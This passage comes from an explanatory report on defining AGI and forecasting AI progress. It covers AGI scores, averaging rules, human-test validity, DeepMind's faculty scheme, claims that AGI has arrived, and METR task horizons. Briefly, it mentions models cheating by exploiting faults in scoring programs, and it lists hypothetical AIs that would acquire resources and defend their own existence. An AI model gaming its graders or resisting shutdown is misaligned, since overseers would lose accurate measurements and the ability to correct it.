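Users worked around this by giving the model all the background again in each session, which works because models can hold a great deal of text in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning that a strength covers for a weakness. A supply officer who forgot everything overnight could likewise reread the whole file each morning, which would work while the file was short. The researchers expect the method to fail for jobs that build up weeks of context, and it is expensive even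 before that point.

### Old scores and a forecast

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are no longer leading models, so their scores are best treated as historical. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model using the same method.

Other scales cover 2026 models but don't compare them with humans. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index on which GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. That is a large improvement, but the index has no human score, so nobody can convert 162 into a percentage of human ability.

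In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had increased his confidence in these numbers. The 95% threshold is well chosen because a model with no points in one domain cannot score more than 90%, and a model above 95% must have earned more than half the points in every domain, including memory.

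Khoja and Hiscott reviewed GPT-5's weaknesses one by one and judged that ordinary engineering would probably fix most of them. On one set of spatial puzzles, for example, an OpenAI model from May 2024 scored 44% and GPT-5 scored 71%, against a human average of 89%. But they thought long-term memory needed a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. The forecast therefore depends heavily on when someone solves long-term memory, which is hard to predict from progress in mathematics or writing.

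### Why the averaging rule matters

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so a model can make up for a weakness in one domain with strength in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a mind doesn't work like this, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on durable storage. Fourati replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of averages called the generalised mean:

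M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains, each from 0 to 1, and p controls how much high scores can offset low ones.

- At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean.
- At p = 0 it would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches, the geometric mean: multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root.
- At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores harder still.
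- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

Suppose a model scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 100% + 0%) / 10, or 90%. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 1 × 1 × … × 0, which is 0%. Whether the model scores near human level therefore depends on the choice of mean. The next table shows how its score changes as its memory improves.

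| Score in the weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when a model goes from no memory to a little, though that difference could determine whether the model can run an office for a month. The geometric mean changes too sharply, jumping from 0% to 79% when the model gains a tenth of human memory, and extending a trend line through those two points would produce a meaningless forecast.

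Fourati avoids choosing a single rule by averaging M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

These results depend heavily on how the formula handles zeros. Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth to stop the formula breaking down. The tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25, so the model with nine perfect domains and no memory gets a geometric mean of 25% instead of 0%. With a floor of one trillionth, it would get 6%. Without a floor, GPT-5's published geometric mean of 16% would be 0%.

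Fourati is encouraged that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where it scored between 10 and 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and puzzle scores can change fast. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, but few people would interpret that score as its percentage progress toward AGI.

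Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits poorly with their own use of an arithmetic mean, and they say that a model that scored 90% overall but had no memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total. In their defense, all of these averages reach 100% only when all ten domains do, so the choice of average affects how far away AGI looks but not what counts as AGI.

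The weights are also a choice. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also builds a generality score on CHC but gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities, so a system that thought perfectly but could neither sense nor move would score 50%. Smaller decisions, such as how to group abilities, also affect the score. McGrew's list has one broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval as two domains. Merging them would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

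### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

A better average does not help if the test scores are misleading. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) compares giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

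Their argument rests on a property called measurement invariance. Psychologists commonly model a person's mark on question i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden trait or ability, λᵢ is how strongly the question depends on it, αᵢ is a constant for that question, and εᵢ is noise. A test is invariant across two groups if members with the same ξ have the same chance of getting each mark, whichever group they belong to. If αᵢ or λᵢ differs between people and machines, equal marks no longer imply equal ability.

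Khoja and Hiscott give a good example, although they are defending the score. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a classic reasoning test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. It works because nearly everyone can see the shapes clearly, so differences in marks come from reasoning. Leading models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a text description of the shapes, so the picture version was partly testing their vision.

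Questionnaires provide stronger statistical evidence. They often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study in which Meyer and colleagues tested 56 language models on 29 psychological instruments and found that the models tended to agree with both statements. Habits of answering, rather than the trait being measured, explained 81 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16% in people's. This finding applies only partly to tests of ability, because a habit of agreeing doesn't produce correct answers to calculus problems.

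How much the objection matters depends on how the score is used. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes between using a score to describe results, to measure an underlying capability and to predict performance. Saying "GPT-5 did these tasks and failed those" describes results and requires no theory of the mind. Calling the result a measure of GPT-5's reasoning requires evidence that the test measures reasoning in machines. Predicting that a model with ten out of ten for reading and writing will draft sound fuel orders requires checking such predictions against real fuel orders. The Pentagon's committee would mostly want predictions, which need the most separate evidence.

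The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper on why researchers should stop using human tests. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't claim that their score predicts automation or economic effects.

### Is there a general factor in models?

There are now enough AI models to run a factor analysis on them, as Spearman's successors did on people. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: one of general knowledge, two of mathematics, one of programming and one of advanced science.

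A single factor accounted for 90% of the differences between these models. Part of that is because newer models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the trend by release date, the share fell to 77%, still far above the 40 to 60% usual in people. Krakauer also cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, in which the share was 66%.

The "fall" in the title comes from comparing two periods. One factor explained 92% of the differences among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer suggests that companies first followed the same recipe of bigger models and more data, then began to specialise. This is plausible, but each period contains only seven models. Later models show signs of another factor, separating hard reasoning from broad recall, but it failed the statistical test in every analysis where Krakauer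 could apply one. A general factor in models is therefore well supported, but its decline is only a possibility.

The comparison with people somewhat favors the models. Psychologists use tests of very different kinds, while Krakauer's core benchmarks are all written tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or code, so their scores should correlate more strongly. None of these benchmarks covers long-term memory. Factor analysis couldn't have detected that gap anyway, because a test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with any other. Models can therefore show a strong general factor, meaning that their abilities rise together, and still get a low AGI score because few of those abilities have reached human level.

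A strong factor is convenient for forecasters because a few benchmarks can stand in for many. If the factor really is weakening, a good result in mathematics will predict programming performance less well than it used to, and will probably predict performance at planning a convoy even less well.

### What the score leaves out

The AGI score gives planning one point out of 100, the same as keeping a beat. It gives no points for pursuing a goal for days, recovering from mistakes or deciding what to do without a question from an examiner. A model could therefore be a poor agent with a score of 100%, or a capable one with a score well below that.

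Hendrycks and colleagues reply that autonomy belongs in other definitions. They list several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" could run indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" could do all the research needed to build better AI. "Cyberwarfare AI" could design and carry out complex attacks on power grids, banks or defence networks, even if it lacked abilities that count towards the AGI score, such as a sense of rhythm. This division makes sense for the Pentagon, which would have to prepare for such a system however it scored. But the committee then needs separate forecasts for agents, usually based on the length of the tasks they can complete.

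### Google DeepMind's profile

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a different scheme in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). They argue that earlier efforts, including the AGI score, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Shane Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, who worked on DeepMind's levels of AGI, co-wrote the paper.

Burnell and colleagues' scheme also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions, including controlling a computer and using tools), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, such as noticing that one doesn't know something. Executive functions include planning, resisting a wrong impulse and switching approach, so planning is much more prominent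 than in the AGI score. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several others. Speed is treated separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

They propose to measure a system in three steps. Researchers first give it a wide range of tests that it cannot have seen before, and an independent body checks both the tests and the results. They then give the same tests to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty. Testing the sample shows how real people would do, which the AGI score leaves open. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AGI score of 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person, not merely someone with a degree, so plenty of well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it.

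Burnell and colleagues don't add up the ten results, which avoids the problem of averaging. But anyone who wants a date for AGI still has to pick a threshold, and an obvious candidate is beating the median person in all ten faculties. Most people would fail that test, even though it requires only above-median performance in each faculty. One person in 1,024 would pass if the faculties were unrelated, and about 9% would pass if each pair had a correlation of 0.5.

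Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and give the human sample the same tools. They admit that this can spoil a test, because a system that looks up historical events on the internet is being tested on search rather than memory.

So far the scheme is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google is offering $200,000 in a public contest for tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps (Burnell and Kelly, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026). Even with good tests, researchers would still have to find out how a weakness in one faculty affects real work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate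 this. They also say that anyone deploying a system should test it on the actual job.

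## Whether AGI has arrived and whether the term is useful

Some people think the AGI row of the committee's table needs no forecast, because AGI already exists. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Within days Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Both men had a commercial interest in saying so, since OpenAI sells the model and trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. They could still be right, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so there is little in their statements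 to check.

### The case that AGI is already here

Four academics at the University of California San Diego made a more careful argument earlier in 2026, in a comment for the journal *Nature*. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their reasoning, which comes down to four steps:

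1. General intelligence means breadth and depth: ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every domain, a human-like mind or superhuman ability. People make mistakes and have large gaps in what they can do, and they still count as intelligent.
3. People judge each other's intelligence by what they do, asking for stronger evidence as the claim gets bolder. Machines deserve the same treatment.
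4. Leading language models supply the evidence that would satisfy us in a person.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is roughly the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. In a March 2025 study at the same university, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The middle tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which almost no one achieves.

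Chen and colleagues claimed only the lower two tiers for machines, but they could now reasonably claim part of the top one. In November 2026, Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century mathematics problem, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The proof also weakens an old objection to language models, that they only recombine their training data and so must fail at new problems.

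Another objection to the claim that AGI has arrived is that models make things up. The reply is that people have false memories too. Some also object that models have no bodies, and the reply is that nobody doubted Stephen Hawking's intelligence, though he worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

The second step seems the weakest. No person can do everything, but people have different gaps, and nearly all adults share a set of ordinary abilities. A ship's crew can therefore cover for a navigator who is very bad at arithmetic. Copies of one model all have the same gaps, so adding more copies doesn't fill them.

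### Easy questions and the best models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models against that floor in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their exam has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models attempted them repeatedly.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly. When only one of several tries had to succeed, they reached 100%. When they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

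Kelly and colleagues accepted a starting question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong in at least one of four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. This selection makes the exam harder than it looks, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

Requiring repeated success also lowers anyone's score. Someone who answers 98% of questions correctly and errs at random will get four in a row right only about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). A fair comparison between AI and people would apply the same rule to both.

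Even so, whether the models match humans on the exam depends on what "matching" means. The 100% figure suggests that the best models have the abilities tested, and the 85.8% figure shows that they do not use them dependably. The first figure is fair evidence that a model is intelligent, since a mathematician who occasionally slips in addition is still intelligent. An officer deciding whether to let the model read drone pictures unsupervised needs a measure of dependability like the second figure, taken on drone pictures.

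Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, dispute the third step instead. They argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, so good answers are weak evidence of judgement or flexible thinking. In their classic example, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but this did not show that they could reason abstractly. In a more recent example, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to sound confident.

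The news example counts against their conclusion. The overconfidence showed up in the models' answers, so behaviour did reveal the difference once someone looked at enough of it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which counts only reward and ignores internal processes. Their stronger argument is that companies train models on questions resembling the tests, so a high score may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues could accept this as a reason for better tests.

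### The case that AGI has not arrived

People who deny that AGI is here usually read "general" more strictly. They require human-level ability across the full range of abilities, or in work that lasts weeks or months. They treat a serious gap as disqualifying, and they point to such gaps in current systems.

In Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that models don't keep learning from experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and still make basic mistakes in logic. He expects AGI within two or three years, so even people who are very optimistic about the technology can think it hasn't arrived yet.

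Severe amnesia is a problem for the whole-profile version. Some people with the condition cannot form new long-term memories but talk and reason normally, and it would be strange to say that they had lost their general intelligence. On the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, they would lose the points for storing memories and fall short of AGI. A machine that falls short does not necessarily lack general intelligence, even if the score is meant to describe a well-educated adult with nothing missing, because such an adult has an unusually complete set of abilities.

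Requiring sustained work avoids most of this difficulty. A navy would not put someone with severe amnesia in charge of a supply office, however well they reasoned, because they would forget what they had ordered a few days earlier. Chen and colleagues would object that this confuses intelligence with usefulness, since they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence rather than parts of it. They may well be right about the word "intelligence", but a defence ministry mostly plans for what machines can be used to do, and the stricter standard suits that purpose better.

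Some of the evidence for this position is weaker than it once seemed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues described AI's proofs of open mathematical problems as merely fast searching and recombining of known techniques, which is harder to maintain after the Riemann hypothesis. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption could keep that number small even if AGI existed.

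### How the definition decides the verdict

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how people can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five families of definition and the position of those who refuse to define AGI. The facts come from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

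| What the definition counts | Example | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Beating an educated adult at many tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing paid work | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers widely |
| Position on a grid | Google DeepMind's levels | No, only "Emerging" |
| A full profile of abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues' score | No, because of gaps such as memory |
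| Learning unfamiliar skills quickly | The ARC-AGI puzzles | No, the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% |
| Nothing, since values decide what counts | Critics of the term | Refuses to answer |

The claim that AI outperforms a "well-educated adult" at "many" tasks sounds stronger than it is because it uses the same phrase as the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Their definition requires AI to match that adult in every domain, whereas anyone making this claim can choose which tasks to count.

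Aguilera Briones also grades each family as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether testers can agree on a result, whether the definition fixes a broad range of abilities in advance, whether it specifies if the machine must act on its own, whether it specifies the comparison, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. The performance family gets one "partial" and four "lows", the worst grades of the five families, and it is the only one that supports the claim. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and graded them alone, so other people might grade them differently. But the result is plausible, because a definition that leaves the tasks open is easy to satisfy.

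One of the "no" verdicts already looks out of date. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series, puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment where it must work out the goal without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the testers use for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and Live Science reports that it needed about half as many actions per level as people did.

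Whether Astra passes therefore depends partly on whether that software counts as part of Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, doesn't regard even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because the test's puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules.

Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. These questions matter to the Pentagon because it buys from companies that have their own definitions. If the committee adopted one of those, the supplier would have a large say in when AGI had officially arrived. A definition written inside the government would only partly solve this, since officials also have budgets to defend. Aguilera Briones therefore wants domestic definitions to be open to public challenge, which an internal Pentagon document like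 the one Harrigan proposed would not be.

### The case for dropping the question

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes roughly the view that governments should stop asking whether AGI has arrived, because the answer depends so heavily on the definition. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praises the White House for leaving AGI out of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It argues that the term is arbitrary and lacks a clear definition, and that policy should focus on how to deploy and adopt AI based on evidence. It adds that talk of imminent disruption brings AI companies more users, data and revenue.

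The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by treating AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. In their view, organisations need years or decades to reorganise their work around an invention, so no single laboratory advance marks the moment when society changes. The Pentagon's Maven system fits this view fairly well, since nine years passed between its start and the 2026 campaign against Iran. Cyberattacks fit it less well, because an attacker can try a new model the day it appears, without waiting for a large organisation to change.

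A third group would still discuss AGI but describe it differently. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and security institutions met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that they found benchmark-based definitions poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or meaningfully shape military or strategic outcomes.

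Speakers used the term AGI for different machines, which hides the fact that each might require a different defense. One described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as "deception machines" that would keep governments and armies in a permanent fog of war, and another as a system that speeds up AI research itself. A country might defend against the first with better software security, the second with better intelligence work, and the third with closer monitoring of AI laboratories.

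But replacing AGI with strategic capabilities doesn't remove the problem of definition. One could argue that AI already shapes military outcomes, given Maven's part in the Iran campaign. "Much of research and development" is no more precise than "most cognitive tasks". Someone still has to specify which research AI must do, how much of it, and how much human help is allowed.

The best argument for keeping the word is that officials need to prepare before they can write such a list. A list of capabilities covers only the dangers its writers thought of, while a broad name lets a government assign people and money to a problem it cannot yet describe in detail. Participants at the Capitol meeting agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early. They favoured steps that would be worthwhile under many different futures, such as building the government's ability to test advanced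 models, and the government can take all of these steps without deciding whether Astra is AGI.

Aguilera Briones distinguishes three uses of a term. A term meant to bring people together around a subject can be vague, and one meant to trigger early precautions can tolerate some false alarms, but one used to settle contracts or legal duties has to be exact. Congress mostly used "AGI" in the first way. Without defining it, lawmakers named 13 senior officials to a committee and gave them a deadline. The term is good enough for that, and probably useful, but too vague for the forecast the committee has to write.

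### "Super intelligence" without a threshold

The US government has adopted the term "superintelligence", which normally marks a higher threshold than AGI. It typically means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, and stricter definitions require it to surpass the best human minds in virtually every field, as Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported on September 29 that the White House had unveiled an order on the term. The order requires agencies to use the term in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes.

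The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, applies the new term "Super Intelligence" to everything that an existing federal statute calls artificial intelligence. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so a program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes could easily qualify as Super Intelligence.

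On November 13, the Pentagon followed by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley still runs the office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes and dealings with industry continue as before. In October, the Marine Corps had told its personnel that "super intelligence" covers the same technologies and leaves the rules on security, privacy, buying and responsible use unchanged. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) notes that some experts call the new name more aspirational than accurate. Some agencies were still using the term "AI" in early December.

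In November, a day after praising the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. They disagree about whether machines have crossed a threshold, and evidence about theorems and cars is relevant to that question. Under the government's usage in the executive order, the question would already be settled, because programs that fit the statute have existed for decades.

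This could cause serious confusion in the committee's report. Section 1535 uses the terms artificial intelligence and AGI, but the order covers reports by agencies. A reader could take the sentence "China will have super intelligence by 2030" to mean either that China will have software of a kind it already uses or that it will have machines that outthink every human. Under the order, the president's science adviser is to propose a statutory definition, which could restore a threshold. Until Congress adopts a definition, forecasters who mean machines that outthink everyone will have to say so.

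## Agentic AI and the length of task it can complete

The Pentagon's committee has to forecast agents as well as AGI. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, while agency is the ability to complete a task by choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. A chatbot without tools can discuss tax law, engine repair and Persian poetry but can't rename a file. An autopilot can only hold an aircraft on course, but it can do so for hours, correcting for every gust.

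Engineers can turn a chatbot into an agent without retraining it by adding software, which testers call a scaffold, that lets it run commands, open web pages and see the results. The agent's performance depends on more than the model's knowledge. Coey's *On Jaggedness* treats an agent's job as a chain of tasks, each with its own chance of success, so weakness at one task can make the whole job fail. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine tasks but only 30% of the time at the tenth will finish about 27% of its jobs. Uneven, or jagged, abilities therefore do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, whose user can ignore the bad answers. Coey expects employers to respond by designing new chains of tasks that AI does well.

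The best models now have a good deal of both properties. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time. Mollick then told it to start a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues.

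Anecdotes like these show what an agent can do at its best. Forecasters need a number they can track over the years, and they most often use METR's task horizon.

### How METR measures a task horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the 50% task horizon as a way to describe AI's abilities in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation now calculates it:

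1. Researchers collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the answer is right.
2. They pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
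3. They give the model a scaffold and run it on each task six times. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, and correct the scores.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and read off the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. One way to write it is

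P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% task horizon and β controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 whatever β is. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the formula gives these chances:

| Time a human needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 92% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
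| 30 minutes | 70% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 32 hours | 16% |

This agent's 80% task horizon is 12 minutes. It has a fair chance of completing some tasks many times longer than its 50% horizon, so finishing one week-long project doesn't mean its horizon is a week.

For long tasks, METR has in mind something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An agent cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work.

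The humans in the comparison are also new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knew the project would often be much faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and its uncertainty

In January 2026, METR published a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. As first published, it gave these rates of growth for the best models' 50% task horizon:

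| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks affects the measured doubling time. On METR's old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the new tasks, the estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% to about three and a half hours, so the trend became steeper although the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which seems right, and it considers the new set an improvement overall.

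A single estimate of a model's time horizon can be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and re-estimating the horizon for each sample. The upper bound is about 13 times the lower bound, a difference of nearly four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether the model was far ahead of the trend or behind it.

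The interval is wide because the model failed too few of the long tasks. It solved 14 of the 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the February estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. The estimate had fallen to 12 hours by April, probably because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on March 3.

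At an 80% success rate, the horizon was far shorter, about one hour and three minutes on the February estimates. An hour is therefore a better guide than 12 hours to the length of task an agent can do dependably, though the agent still fails one time in five at that length. People who hear that an agent can do 12-hour tasks will probably overestimate it, assuming it can be trusted with a long day's work.

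Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

### What a constant failure rate would predict

How much shorter should the 80% horizon be? The simplest model assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. If λ is that failure rate, the chance of getting through a task of length t without a fatal mistake is e^(−λt), and the two horizons follow:

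- At the 50% horizon, e^(−λt) = 0.5, so t = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.693 / λ.
- At the 80% horizon, e^(−λt) = 0.8, so t = −ln 0.8 / λ, or about 0.223 / λ.
- Dividing the second by the first gives 0.223 / 0.693, or about 0.32.

The failure rate cancels out, so the ratio of an agent's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon should be 0.32 for good and bad agents alike. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes.

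Real agents have mostly done worse than this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimated that model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes for 80%. For a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives about 16 hours at 50%, and Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives about 4 hours at 80%.

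| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 | 4 h 40 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | about 0.25 | about 5 h 10 min |

Mythos Preview comes much closer to the prediction, but its 50% figure is at the limit of what METR can measure. If the true figure is higher, the ratio is lower.

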